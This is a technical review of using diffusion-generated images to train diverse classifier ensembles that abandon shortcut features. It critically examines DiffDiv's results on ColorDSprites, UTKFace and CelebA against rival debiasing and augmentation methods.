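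A partly trained generator could then draw hearts and the colour green well while its first, noisiest steps still set colour and shape almost independently. With more training, it would learn the link between them, and the originative phase would end. This explanation fits the order of the three phases, but testing it directly would require measuring the generator's errors at each noise level as the new combinations disappear.

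Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, provide related evidence that diffusion models first learn the smooth part of the denoising function, where the guess changes gradually with the input, and only much later learn the abrupt changes needed to copy single training images. Smoothness alone would not produce blue triangles, however. In the two-number example, the best straight-line denoiser already depends on $c+s$, so it ties colour to shape and would produce points between $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, something like a purple shape halfway between a triangle and a square.

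Bonnaire and colleagues found that generators make good images well before they start to copy their training images. On small grey photographs of faces, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, however many training images there were. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training image, so larger datasets delayed it. This explains how a generator avoids reproducing its training set, but the new images it makes before copying begins still match the population the training set came from. If that population has no blue triangles, this kind of generalisation gives no reason to expect the generator to draw one.

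The timing also suggests that the generator stops making new combinations at the end of the originative phase because it has learned the correlation, not because it has begun copying training images. Bonnaire and colleagues' rates imply that a generator trained on a dataset as large as ColorDSprites would start copying after about 100 times the training it needs to produce good images. In DiffDiv, the originative phase on ColorDSprites ends after only ten times the training it took to begin. The comparison is rough because the data and training settings differ.

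### Are the samples counterfactuals?

Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) already called the generated images counterfactuals in an early workshop version of the work, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*. They also claimed that diffusion models inherently represent features independently, even when the features are correlated in the training data. If the ColorDSprites generator drew its four features independently, about 96% of its images would be new combinations at every stage of training. But the share of new combinations falls in the exact phase, so a well-trained generator does not draw the features independently. The later versions claim only that new combinations appear at particular stages.

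The word "counterfactual" is also misleading. A counterfactual of a red triangle would be the same triangle in blue, with its position, size and angle unchanged. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2024) makes such images by adding or removing a shortcut feature in an existing image. If a heart-disease classifier's prediction changes when a pacemaker is removed from an otherwise unchanged scan, the pacemaker caused the change. This test requires the engineers to name the pacemaker as a suspected shortcut.

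DiffDiv draws each image from fresh noise, so there is no original to compare it with. Of the 78 new combinations in ColorDSprites, 24 differ from the nearest training combination in one feature, and the other 54 differ in at least two. Each of the six new combinations in UTKFace differs from a training combination in one feature, but a generated girl is still a different person from any boy in the training set, with a different pose and lighting.

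A disagreement loss does not need matched pairs, so unmatched images can still serve as conflict inputs. But without matched pairs, the engineers lose control over everything else that varies, such as blur, and the models could use those differences to disagree.

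## How many models abandon the shortcut after training on diffusion images?

Generated images of blue triangles are useful only if classifiers trained to disagree on them learn something other than colour. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Shortcut Bias Mitigation via Ensemble Diversity Using Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, which is the DiffDiv paper under another title. They trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18s, which are standard 18-layer image classifiers. The labelled training images came from ColorDSprites, UTKFace and CelebA, and the competing features in them were completely correlated. In CelebA, those features were pale skin and an oval face.

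Each ensemble also received 3,000 unlabelled generated images to disagree on. The generators were stopped in the originative phase, after 100, 800 and 1,200 epochs respectively. For comparison, the researchers trained one ensemble per dataset without a disagreement loss, and others that disagreed on real images from the same dataset in which the features no longer went together. These real images are the target data that generated images would have to replace.

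Training minimised the ordinary classification loss plus $\gamma$ times a disagreement loss, with $\gamma$ tuned on real decorrelated images. The researchers tried five disagreement losses:

- The cross-entropy loss rewards a model for giving a low probability to the label that another model chooses.
- The DivDis loss asks for statistically independent predictions and balanced labels, as before.
- The KL loss rewards a large Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' predictions on the same image.
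- The L1 and L2 losses reward each model for moving away from the ensemble's average prediction, measured by absolute or squared differences.

Apart from DivDis, all of these can reward a model that merely reverses the colour rule.

### The cue test

To find out which feature a model uses, the researchers score it on one test set per feature. The images combine features in ways the training data did not, and in each set a single feature determines the correct label. For example, a small blue triangle might have label 1 in the scale test, 2 in the shape test and 3 in the colour test. The model counts as using the feature whose test set it scores highest on.

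The test comes from *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, where Scimeca and colleagues prove that it unambiguously identifies a pure rule. If all combinations are equally common, a model that always follows colour scores 100% on the colour test and $1/L$ on every other test, where $L$ is the number of labels. $1/L$ is 33.3% for ColorDSprites and 50% for the faces.

The test is less informative about a model that follows no feature well. Suppose one model scores 97% on scale and 34% on colour, and another scores 36% and 34%. Both count as having left colour for scale, though the second is barely better than guessing on either feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise a widely used test of shape against texture on similar grounds in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Its score is the number of correct shape answers divided by the number of correct shape and texture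 answers combined, so a model with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. A rising shape score may only mean that the model has become worse at texture. They recommend measuring how well a model recognises each feature separately.

### The results

Without a disagreement loss, all 100 models used colour on ColorDSprites, ethnicity on UTKFace and pale skin on CelebA. With one, some models left these shortcuts. This table gives the percentage of each ensemble that did:

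| Disagreement loss | Colour: diffusion | Colour: real | Ethnicity: diffusion | Ethnicity: real | Pale skin: diffusion | Pale skin: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4 | 1 | 6 | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| DivDis | 6 | 14 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| KL | 11 | 9 | 6 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| L1 | 11 | 9 | 23 | 38 | 8 | 14 |
| L2 | 7 | 16 | 17 | 37 | 9 | 12 |
| Average | 7.8 | 9.8 | 10.8 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

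(The paper's text gives 14% as the highest figure for colour with real images, but its own table has 16%, under the L2 loss.)

On ColorDSprites and CelebA, about as many models abandoned the shortcut after training on diffusion images as after training on real ones. Most of the differences on these two datasets could be chance, since with 100 models a share of 8% has a standard error of nearly three percentage points even if the models are independent. On UTKFace, real images led more models to abandon the shortcut than diffusion images did under every loss, and on average about two and a half times as many.

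Most models that stopped relying on the shortcut switched to the next easiest feature. Across the five losses, 39 of the 500 models trained with diffusion images stopped relying on colour. Of these, 32 switched to scale, four to shape and three to orientation. On UTKFace, 54 models stopped relying on ethnicity, of which 53 switched to gender and one to age. The spread was slightly wider with real images, where 11 of 134 switched to age. A designer who wanted a shape model would have had four of the 500 to choose from, none of them from the ensembles trained with the cross-entropy, DivDis or KL loss.

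Disagreement also reduced accuracy on new images that had the same correlation as the training data. The ensembles without a disagreement loss averaged 100% on ColorDSprites, 92.0% on UTKFace and 85.7% on CelebA. The others averaged:

| Disagreement loss | ColorDSprites: diffusion | ColorDSprites: real | UTKFace: diffusion | UTKFace: real | CelebA: diffusion | CelebA: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
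| Cross-entropy | 85.6% | 86.5% | 83.6% | 86.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| DivDis | 91.6% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 85.9% | 85.7% | 84.3% |
| KL | 78.6% | 82.2% | 83.7% | 81.8% | 67.2% | 81.2% |
| L1 | 78.4% | 81.3% | 81.6% | 84.7% | 65.9% | 72.4% |
| L2 | 76.2% | 72.9% | 75.7% | 79.8% | 65.0% | 65.1% |

The losses that led the most models to abandon the shortcut also tended to lower accuracy the most. With diffusion images, DivDis lowered accuracy the least on ColorDSprites and CelebA, but only 6% and 0% of the models there abandoned the shortcut.

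### Is the method on par with real data?

Between 77% and 100% of the models still used the shortcut under every loss, so an ensemble vote would normally follow colour, ethnicity or pale skin. In an ICLR 2025 workshop abstract, Scimeca and colleagues describe diversification with diffusion images as "on par" with earlier work that relies on collecting extra data, and as "sufficient to remove dependence on shortcut cues". The second claim is true of some individual models at most, not of the ensembles as a whole.

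The second claim is better supported on two of the three datasets, but real images are easy to match there, since at least 84 of the 100 models trained with real decorrelated images still used colour under every loss. This is surprising given how well two-model ensembles did with target data in the D-BAT and DivDis experiments. Ensemble size may be part of the reason, since Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis got worse as they added heads, up to 64.

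The conflict rate may also explain the DivDis row. The real images seem to come only from combinations that the training data lack. In CelebA, with two features of two groups each, every such image is a conflict input, so the DivDis loss does not favour an oval-face model over a copy of the pale-skin model. On UTKFace, if the six new combinations are equally common, ethnicity and gender conflict on two thirds of the images, whereas independent features would conflict on half. On ColorDSprites, colour conflicts with each of the other features on 54 of the 78 new combinations, or 69%, close to the 67% expected for independent three-group features. The share of models that left the shortcut with real images rises as the conflict rate gets closer to that of independent features, from 0% on CelebA to 6% on UTKFace and 14% on ColorDSprites. This is an inference from only three numbers, but it suggests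 that a different mix of real images might have made a stronger baseline.

### Different answers without different features

The claim that diffusion images match real ones is also based on a different measurement, the diversity of the models' outputs. On a scale normalised for each loss, Scimeca and colleagues found that diversity with diffusion images was almost always within 5% of diversity with real images. Both were typically more than 50% above the ensemble trained without a disagreement loss. Yet on UTKFace, the number of models that abandoned the ethnicity shortcut differed by a factor of two and a half between the two kinds of images.

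These results are consistent because output diversity measures how often or how strongly models differ, whatever the reason. Take 100 models with two possible labels. If 50 follow colour and 50 follow shape, two randomly chosen models give different answers on about half of the conflict inputs. If all 100 guess at random, two randomly chosen models also differ on about half. The two ensembles are about equally diverse by this measure, but only the first contains models that follow shape.

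Output diversity is enough when the aim is to recognise unfamiliar images, as with the shuffled patches, because it doesn't matter then whether any head has learned a new feature. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) has this aim. It trains several heads on satellite images, blurring each image with a probability of 0.3. All heads learn the correct labels on the clean images and learn to give different outputs on the blurred ones. Removing a shortcut does require a new feature, so the cue test is a more relevant measure of that than output diversity, despite its weaknesses.

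### Did the models learn another feature or just get worse?

Some of the models that abandoned the shortcut may not have learned anything in its place. The published figures don't give the accuracy of those models separately, so they allow some inferences about this but not a definite answer.

Switching completely from colour to scale should barely reduce accuracy on correlated images, since both features predict every label. Scale may be somewhat harder to recognise, but a large drop in accuracy suggests that models have stopped doing the task properly. With the KL loss and diffusion images, 11 of the 100 models stopped relying on colour on ColorDSprites, and average accuracy was 78.6%. Even if those 11 had all been guessing, the other 89 would have averaged only about 84%, so training for disagreement also reduced the accuracy of many models that still counted as colour models.

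On CelebA, models abandoned the shortcut, pale skin, mainly where accuracy had fallen sharply. Average accuracy was 72.4% or lower in the five settings where at least 4% of the models abandoned it, and 74.5% or higher in the five where at most 1% did. As a model gets worse at recognising pale skin, its score on that test falls towards 50%, so a slightly higher score on the oval-face test is enough to reclassify it. This could happen even if the model got no better at recognising oval faces.

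The evidence is stronger in the early workshop version, where more models left the shortcut but accuracy was much lower. With the KL loss and diffusion images, Scimeca and colleagues counted 46% of models as having left ethnicity, with 25% moving to age and 21% to gender. Average accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that guesses scores about the same on all three tests, so it would be assigned to each feature about a third of the time. If 69 of the 100 models had been guessing, about 46 would have counted as leaving ethnicity, split evenly between age and gender. If the rest had kept the normal accuracy of 93.1%, the average would have been about 63%. Guessing alone could therefore explain this result. It does not explain the result with the L1 loss in the same version, where 33% of models moved to gender and only 5% to age.

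Some models clearly did change. In the later version, 29% of the UTKFace models trained with the cross-entropy loss and real images moved away from ethnicity. Accuracy across all the models in that setup averaged 86.5%, with a standard deviation of four points. If that is the spread across the 100 models, as it appears to be, those 29 cannot average much below 80%, so they were still doing the task while scoring best on another feature. With the L1 loss and diffusion images, 23% of models moved away from ethnicity, but the standard deviation across all models was 11 points, so by the same calculation those 23% could have averaged as little as 61%. They may have been accurate too, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

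An accurate model that has stopped relying mainly on ethnicity may not rely mainly on gender either. When Scimeca and colleagues introduced the cue test, they noticed that age, gender and ethnicity together did not fully explain how well networks classified the UTKFace images, and they suspected another, unlabelled shortcut. The cue test compares only the features the researchers included, so it would assign a model that used this unknown feature to whichever of the three the model matched best.

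Scimeca and colleagues also plotted the scores of ten models per ensemble. Several relied much less on the shortcut than the models trained without disagreement, and some of these, including one diffusion-trained model in each dataset, relied more on another measured feature. So some models trained on diffusion images do switch features, but the number that abandoned the shortcut probably overestimates how many learned a usable alternative.

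### A few good models may be enough

The method can be useful even if most of the ensemble still relies on the shortcut. Scimeca and colleagues point to model selection, as in DivDis, as a way to remove models that don't fit the task. On this view, low average accuracy and a large majority of models that rely on colour are acceptable. If six of 100 models have learned scale, and scale is the intended feature, a developer needs to find only one of them.

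This is a reasonable defence of the small shares, and it makes the 100-model ensemble easier to understand as a pool of candidates. But it assumes that selection finds a good model, which the experiment doesn't show because the published accuracies are averages over the whole ensemble. It also assumes that the pool contains a model that uses the intended feature. The pool often had no such model for shape, orientation or age, so choosing more carefully among colour, scale and gender models would not have helped.

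The defence also makes the comparison with real data a weaker measure of practical value. If one good model is enough, moving 29 instead of six matters mainly because it makes a good model easier to find and gives more choice among accurate ones. A better comparison would report the accuracy of the best scale, shape or gender model from each ensemble, since this could differ greatly even between ensembles in which the same share of models abandons the shortcut.

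### More disagreement images

Scimeca and colleagues also tested whether the number of disagreement images limited the results. They made the disagreement set as large as the labelled training set, using real images instead of generated ones.

| Disagreement loss | Colour: original set | Colour: matched set | Ethnicity: original set | Ethnicity: matched set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1% | 8% | 29% | 27% |
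| DivDis | 14% | 18% | 6% | 24% |
| KL | 9% | 10% | 24% | 32% |
| L1 | 9% | 10% | 38% | 34% |
| L2 | 16% | 14% | 37% | 42% |

On ColorDSprites, the average share of models that stopped using colour rose only from 9.8% to 12.0% with the matched set of 34,998 images. If the original set contained 3,000 images, the matched set was almost twelve times as large. A shortage of images therefore does not explain why most models kept using colour.

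On UTKFace the average rose from 26.8% to 31.8%, mostly because of DivDis. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that faces are more complex and need more examples. But the matched set had 1,634 images, fewer than 3,000, so it isn't clear that the UTKFace set grew at all. The supplement also describes real disagreement sets 30% the size of the training set. That would be about 490 faces, in which case the number more than tripled. The CelebA results are identical to those in the main experiment down to the standard deviations, so they add no evidence.

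The loss that gained most on UTKFace also changed between versions. In the workshop version, the share of models that abandoned the ethnicity shortcut rose from 19% to 39% with the cross-entropy loss, but only from 8% to 9% with DivDis. In the later version, DivDis gained 18 points and cross-entropy fell by two. These swings suggest that the figures for any single loss depend heavily on settings or chance. Still, the 39% result is the best one for disagreement training on these faces, because average accuracy was 90.2% with a spread of only two points, so nearly all of those models must have remained accurate.

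The test used only real images, so it does not show whether more diffusion images would help. They would cost little to produce, but if generated images fail on UTKFace because too few of them contain a clear conflict between ethnicity and gender, drawing more from the same generator would not change that proportion.

### Later tests and rival methods

Scimeca and colleagues presented DiffDiv as a talk at the ICLR 2025 workshop on spurious correlations. No one appears to have independently replicated its ensemble results or tested its generated images at a larger scale. The closest large experiment is SED on ImageNet, by Rubinstein and colleagues, who include several of the DiffDiv researchers. That experiment used no generated images, so it does not show whether DiffDiv would scale.

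Delzer and Bender (2026) also leave DiffDiv out of their comparison of methods for correcting shortcuts, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They reimplemented five methods and tested them with little data and very strong correlations. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistently effective. It adds altered versions of training images to the training set, using an explanation tool that changes each image just enough to reverse the classifier's decision. Each altered image forms a matched pair with its original, and DiffDiv lacks such pairs. The method also corrects one model instead of producing many candidates. Its success is some evidence that generated images can help correct shortcuts, but not that training models to disagree on unmatched images does.

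Another rival, *Diffusing DeBias* (NeurIPS 2025), starts from the opposite assumption, that diffusion models reproduce the shortcut. It trains a generator that takes the desired class as input, and the resulting images exaggerate the correlation. A classifier trained on these images becomes strongly biased, and existing debiasing methods can use it to identify and counteract the shortcut. This improved on the previous best results on every benchmark tested. The two approaches are compatible if DiffDiv's generators break the correlation only when stopped early, but *Diffusing DeBias* has the advantage of relying on what diffusion models normally do.

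*Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) uses the same face collections as DiffDiv and generates images separately for each group with versions of Stable Diffusion, some fine-tuned. This gives direct control over which combinations appear, but someone has to name the groups first, and Stable Diffusion has already learned from a vast collection of outside images.

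A diffusion model can also serve as the classifier. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) trains one to model the images for each label, then chooses the label under which a new image is most likely. On CelebA, with hair colour as the intended feature and gender as the shortcut, it reached 90% accuracy averaged over the classes while its generated faces still had obvious flaws. As training continued, the model gave blond men a higher probability, so its link between hair colour and gender weakened. In DiffDiv, longer training strengthened the link between features, likely because DiffDiv's training images contain no counterexamples, whereas this version of CelebA includes some blond men.

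## How does the generator limit which features can be separated?

In DiffDiv, most of the models that stopped relying on colour switched to scale, and very few switched to shape. Scale may be easier for networks to learn. The generated images could also be responsible, because a disagreement loss can only act on differences that appear in the images it receives.

Let $G$ be the distribution of images that a generator produces. The disagreement loss of a hypothesis $h$ against a partner $h_1$ is an average over those images, $\mathbb E_{x\sim G}[A_x(h_1,h)]$. Now take two hypotheses $h$ and $h'$ that both fit the training data, and let

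$$\delta=P_{x\sim G}\big(h(x)\neq h'(x)\big)$$

be the probability that they label a generated image differently. If $\delta$ is zero and the two are equally confident, they have the same disagreement loss against every partner and at every weight $\alpha$. This is also true of DivDis, because its mutual information depends only on the answers that the heads give to those images. Training may still arrive at $h$ rather than $h'$, but the disagreement loss will not be the reason.

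Drawing more images helps only if $\delta$, the chance that a generated image separates the two hypotheses, is above zero. The chance that none of $n$ images separates them is $(1-\delta)^n$, which is 1 for every $n$ if $\delta$ is zero. If one image in a thousand separates them, a set of 3,000 images, the number DiffDiv uses, has about a 5% chance of containing no such image.

### A generator that ties texture to shape

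Suppose the training set contains red striped triangles with label 1 and blue plain squares with label 0, so that colour, shape and texture predict the label equally well. The generator combines colours and shapes freely, but its triangles are always striped and its squares are always plain.

| Image | Colour rule | Shape rule | Texture rule | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red striped triangle | 1 | 1 | 1 | training, generated |
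| Blue plain square | 0 | 0 | 0 | training, generated |
| Blue striped triangle | 0 | 1 | 1 | generated |
| Red plain square | 1 | 0 | 0 | generated |
| Red plain triangle | 1 | 1 | 0 | deployment only |
| Blue plain triangle | 0 | 1 | 0 | deployment only |
| Red striped square | 1 | 0 | 1 | deployment only |
| Blue striped square | 0 | 0 | 1 | deployment only |

The training labels fix the labels of two of the eight rows, which leaves $2^6=64$ possible labelling rules. The generated images cover only two more rows, so they sort the 64 rules into four groups of 16. No loss computed on these images can distinguish rules in the same group, and the shape rule and the texture rule are in the same group. A second model that no longer relies on colour may therefore rely on texture instead, and if so it will mislabel every plain triangle in deployment.

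Training a third model does not solve this, because the loss penalises an ensemble that contains both the shape rule and the texture rule, which is the ensemble the designers need. A shape head and a texture head give the same answer to every generated image, so their predictions have the maximum mutual information of one bit, which the DivDis loss penalises. D-BAT likewise penalises a third model for following texture if the second already follows shape.

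Scimeca and colleagues report only the overall share of new combinations for DiffDiv, so their figures do not show which features its generator separates. A generator that varied only colour could produce nine combinations, six of them new. If all nine were equally common, two thirds of its images would count as new, yet scale, shape and orientation would remain perfectly correlated with one another.

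Combinations missing from the generated images were probably not the main reason so many models switched to scale. When the ensembles disagreed on real decorrelated images, 40 of the 49 models that left colour switched to scale, almost the same share as with generated images. The result for faces is less clear. With real images, 11 of the 134 models that left ethnicity switched to age, compared with one of 54 with generated images. At the real-image rate, about four of those 54 would have switched to age. The generator may therefore have rarely separated age from ethnicity, but the difference could also be chance.

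### Disagreeing by recognising the generator

Even when a generator separates the right features, artefacts such as blur or a faint regular pattern can distinguish generated images from real ones. The second model can then reverse the colour rule only on generated images and learn nothing about shape. Similarly, a D-BAT model could reverse the digit rule only on images of frogs and cats.

In the earlier colour-and-shape calculation, at a conflict rate of 0.1, this empty solution has a D-BAT loss of about 0.01 nats, against 4.15 for the shape rule. It can win without recognising most of the generated images. If the model recognises a share $d$ of them and copies the colour rule on the rest, its loss is

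$$d\cdot0.01+(1-d)\cdot4.61.$$

This is the shape rule's formula with $d$ in place of the conflict rate $r$. The empty solution therefore has the lower loss whenever $d$ exceeds $r$, as long as the model rarely mistakes a real training image for a generated one. At a conflict rate of 0.1, recognising one generated image in five lowers the loss to 3.69.

Raising the conflict rate to 1 only produces a tie. DivDis has the same weakness. A head that reverses the colour rule on half of the generated images is independent of a colour head, so the mutual information between them is zero. The shape rule's mutual information with the colour head is 0.53 bits at a conflict rate of 0.1, and it ties at zero only when the rate reaches 0.5.

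When the losses tie, the network will probably learn whichever solution is easier. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that this limits D-BAT, since a bad choice of extra inputs can introduce another shortcut, and the method fails when telling the two sets of inputs apart is easier than learning diverse features. They also report that larger networks needed smaller disagreement weights, and explain that a large network can more easily disagree without using different features.

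For tumour detection with a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, Pagliardini and colleagues tried six weights for the disagreement loss, from 0.1 down to one millionth. The smallest worked best, so an even smaller one might have done better. At that weight, cutting the disagreement loss from 4.61 to 0.01 improves the objective only about as much as raising the model's confidence in a correct label from 99.9995% to 100%. Network size cannot fully explain why such a small weight worked best, because the same type of network worked best with a weight of one ten-thousandth on the water bird images. Pagliardini and colleagues also attribute the small value to the tissue images' similarity to the training data. A small weight does not change which solution has the lower disagreement loss.

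### How easily can networks spot generated images?

Recent detection research suggests that large pretrained networks can easily separate generated images from real ones. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of DINOv3, a network pretrained on images without captions. Although all the generated training images came from one version of Stable Diffusion, the classifier averaged 94.3% on nine collections of images found in the wild. The same approach with another pretrained network averaged 84.8%. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, found that such simple classifiers matched or beat specialised detectors. They link this to the generated images in the networks' web pretraining data. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*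 (2026) describes how CLIP's features separate the two kinds of images even before anyone trains a detector.

These studies deliberately trained detectors or examined existing features, so they show that the signal is available but do not show that disagreement training uses it. An ensemble built on frozen pretrained features would have the signal from the start, and each new head could use it with little more than one linear direction.

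DiffDiv reports no test of whether models change their answers only on generated images, and its results point in different directions. A model that does this should keep its normal accuracy on real images. Average accuracy on the coloured shapes fell under every loss, so for many models the changes were not confined to generated images. The DivDis ensemble on CelebA is more consistent with this explanation, since it lost no accuracy and none of its models stopped relying on the shortcut, but the result would look the same if the loss had had no effect.

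The researchers measured diversity on real decorrelated images when they tuned the disagreement weight. If they did the same in the main comparison, the high diversity of the diffusion-trained ensembles is evidence against a pure artefact solution, because models with that solution would all follow colour on real images and so agree with one another.

### Evidence from labelled augmentation

The clearest evidence that classifiers exploit artefacts comes from labelled augmentation, in which engineers add correctly labelled generated images to the training set. In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) point out that this can replace one shortcut with another. Suppose 95 of 100 real land birds are on land, and 95 of 100 real water birds are on water. To balance the backgrounds, the engineers add 90 generated land birds on water and 90 generated water birds on land.

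Background alone no longer predicts the bird, but background combined with the source of the image does. Every generated image with water shows a land bird, while 95% of the real ones show a water bird. A model that predicts the bird matching the background on real images, and the opposite bird on generated ones, classifies 370 of the 380 images correctly (97%) without using any information about the bird itself. This is the same empty solution as in disagreement training, except that here training on the labels favors it.

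Qraitem and colleagues prove that some dependence of this kind remains however engineers augment a biased dataset, because adding generated images does not change the correlation within the real ones. The theorem does not show that a network will exploit this dependence, so they compared ways of combining real photographs of dogs and birds with images from Stable Diffusion. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of animal and background, averaged over several strengths of the correlation.

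| Training | Real test images | Generated test images |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% | not reported |
| Real images plus a balanced generated set | 48.9% | 80.7% |
| Real images, with generated ones filling the gaps | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| Generated images first, then real ones | 72.6% | 89.2% |

Keeping the two sources in separate training stages worked best. In the mixed setups, the networks represented real and generated images as two separate clusters, and maps of what they relied on sometimes highlighted generation errors, such as a dog's foot with three toes. Some of the advantage of separate stages may come from pretraining rather than from avoiding artefacts. The order of the stages matters, since training on real images first gave only 59.6%.

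This remedy does not carry over directly to disagreement training, which needs real and generated images together. The labels on the real images keep the models from simply giving wrong answers to the generated ones. One possible alternative is to add generated red triangles and blue squares to the labelled set, so that a model can no longer use an artefact to identify the images on which to reverse its answers. Their labels would be unambiguous because all the features agree, but someone would have to pick them out, and the approach seems to be untested.

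Labelled augmentation also requires something different from the generator. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) trained four kinds of generators only on the classifier's training images, as DiffDiv does, and added their labelled output to the training set. They estimated a lower bound on the gap between real and generated images, using the largest difference between a classifier's error rates on the two. On five of six datasets, generators with a larger gap tended to help less. Ordinary augmentations such as crops and shifts also achieved most of the largest gains with the same number of training steps.

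The gap Kua and Song were estimating is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of images. When the correlation is complete, the training distribution gives conflict inputs a probability of zero and the generator gives them a probability of $r$, its conflict rate, so the distance is at least $r$. A generator with a conflict rate of 0.5 therefore has a distance of at least 0.5, out of a maximum of 1, which would count against it by their measure. A generator can thus be good for labelled augmentation because it reproduces the correlation that it must break to be useful for disagreement training.

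### The inputs have to suit the network

Networks of different types may start from different shortcuts, so a set of inputs that works for one may fail for another. Benoit and colleagues built such a case for D-BAT from photographs of ten everyday categories, which the correct rule splits into two groups of five. They added two shortcut rules, one easy for an MLP, a basic network whose structure doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, and one easy for a ResNet-18.

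All three rules agreed on each of the roughly 12,000 training images. The researchers then chose about 24,000 unlabelled images in one of two ways and left the training set unchanged.

| Unlabelled images | MLP accuracy | ResNet-18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's shortcut is always wrong, the ResNet's half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet's shortcut is always wrong, the MLP's half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

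The test images came from the same selection as the unlabelled ones. With each selection, only one of the networks has a conflict rate of 1, the rate that suits D-BAT. The conflict rate therefore depends on both the images and which shortcut the network learns first. When the researchers gradually changed one selection into the other, one network's accuracy fell steadily as the other's rose.

A second pair of networks showed a milder version of the same reversal. On inputs that suited the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, it scored 76.4% and the ResNet scored 58.1%. On inputs that suited the ResNet, the transformer scored 68.1% and the ResNet 79.0%. Benoit and colleagues designed the shortcuts to fit each network and replaced some of the shortcut labels with the network's own predictions, so the experiment shows that a reversal can happen, but not how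 often it would happen by accident.

In the striped-triangle example, shape and texture agree on every generated image. If the first model learns colour, these images push the second model away from colour and towards shape or texture. If the first model learns texture, they push the second model away from both texture and shape, so it would learn colour and no model would learn shape.

Benoit and colleagues also compared networks on the water birds, with the background completely correlated with the bird in training and the same unlabelled photographs for every network. These are accuracies on the worst combination of bird and background:

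| Network | Ordinary training | D-BAT, second model | DivDis, best head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained to fill in hidden patches | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |

Pretraining on ImageNet raised the ResNet's scores by more than 45 points with either method. The transformer pretrained on the same labels did almost as well with D-BAT, but with DivDis it did worse than ordinary training. All the unlabelled photographs in these tests were real. If they had been generated, the pretrained features that seem to help a network learn about birds might also have helped it recognise the generator's images.

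### Would a large pretrained generator help?

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion is trained on outside images, so it can produce a blue triangle without relying on a small generator's errors. Engineers can also name the combination they want in the prompt, as Qraitem and colleagues did with backgrounds and animals. If the images matched the prompts, engineers could set the conflict rate, making every image a conflict input for D-BAT or the appropriate share for DivDis.

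However, researchers can only request features they have thought of. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), a study of generated chest X-rays, adding the generated images improved a classifier for fluid around the lungs. But the condition was correlated with the patient's sex, which the researchers had not included in their causal graph. *SAGE* (2026) avoids naming features by grouping the training images into clusters and generating more images for the underrepresented ones. It reports good results on four datasets, including the water birds and CelebA. This approach would probably struggle with a complete correlation, where there is no small cluster of blue triangles to expand.

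The generator's own correlations can also keep features from being separated, even when the prompt names the right ones. *BiasIG* (2026) measured social biases in eight text-to-image models and found that what it calls implicit bias was strongest for race and age, two of the features DiffDiv tries to separate in faces. Three methods for reducing this bias in Stable Diffusion had uneven effects across attributes. *How Bias Binds* (2025) found that extra context in a prompt, such as "wearing a pink hat", can amplify a spurious correlation. A prompt for an unusual combination may therefore also change features it doesn't mention.

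Editing existing images has similar problems to generating new ones. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that text-guided editors infer how features are related from correlations in their training data, so even a small edit can cause spurious changes. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), some fast editing methods change hair colour and gender together. If every edit did this, no number of edited faces could separate the two features.

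*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* reduces the problem by restricting changes to a small region, which works for a pacemaker but not for a feature spread across the whole face. *DDB* (2025) also edits selected regions, then uses an ordinarily trained classifier to help filter out unsuitable images. Its labelled images reduced reliance on spurious correlations on various datasets.

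In labelled augmentation, generated images that copy the correlations in the real data can help less than balanced ones. Qraitem and colleagues tested this on celebrity photographs, with smiling as the intended feature and gender as the shortcut. They pretrained one classifier on balanced generated images and another on generated images that copied the bias of the real data, then trained both on the real photographs. Accuracy on the worst combination of smiling and gender was 82.3% for the first and 69.6% for the second. The biased images still helped, since training without any generated images gave 58.9%. Disagreement training could not benefit in this way from images that copied a complete correlation.

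Generated images also tend to be typical examples of their class, according to *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026). Classifiers trained on real data recognised the generated examples more reliably than matched real ones. The researchers had picked about 50 good examples per method by hand, which may have favoured typical images. Still, the usual features occur together in a typical image, so such an image is unlikely to be a conflict input.

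Adding many balanced generated images can still make a classifier worse. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) added 40,000 labelled, demographically balanced generated scans to real ones. With 40,000 real scans, the score for the worst subgroup was 0.31, compared with 0.17 for training on all the real scans alone (1 is perfect and 0 is guessing). With only 500 real scans, adding the generated scans made the classifier worse, because the differences between generated and real scans outweighed what it could learn from the real ones.

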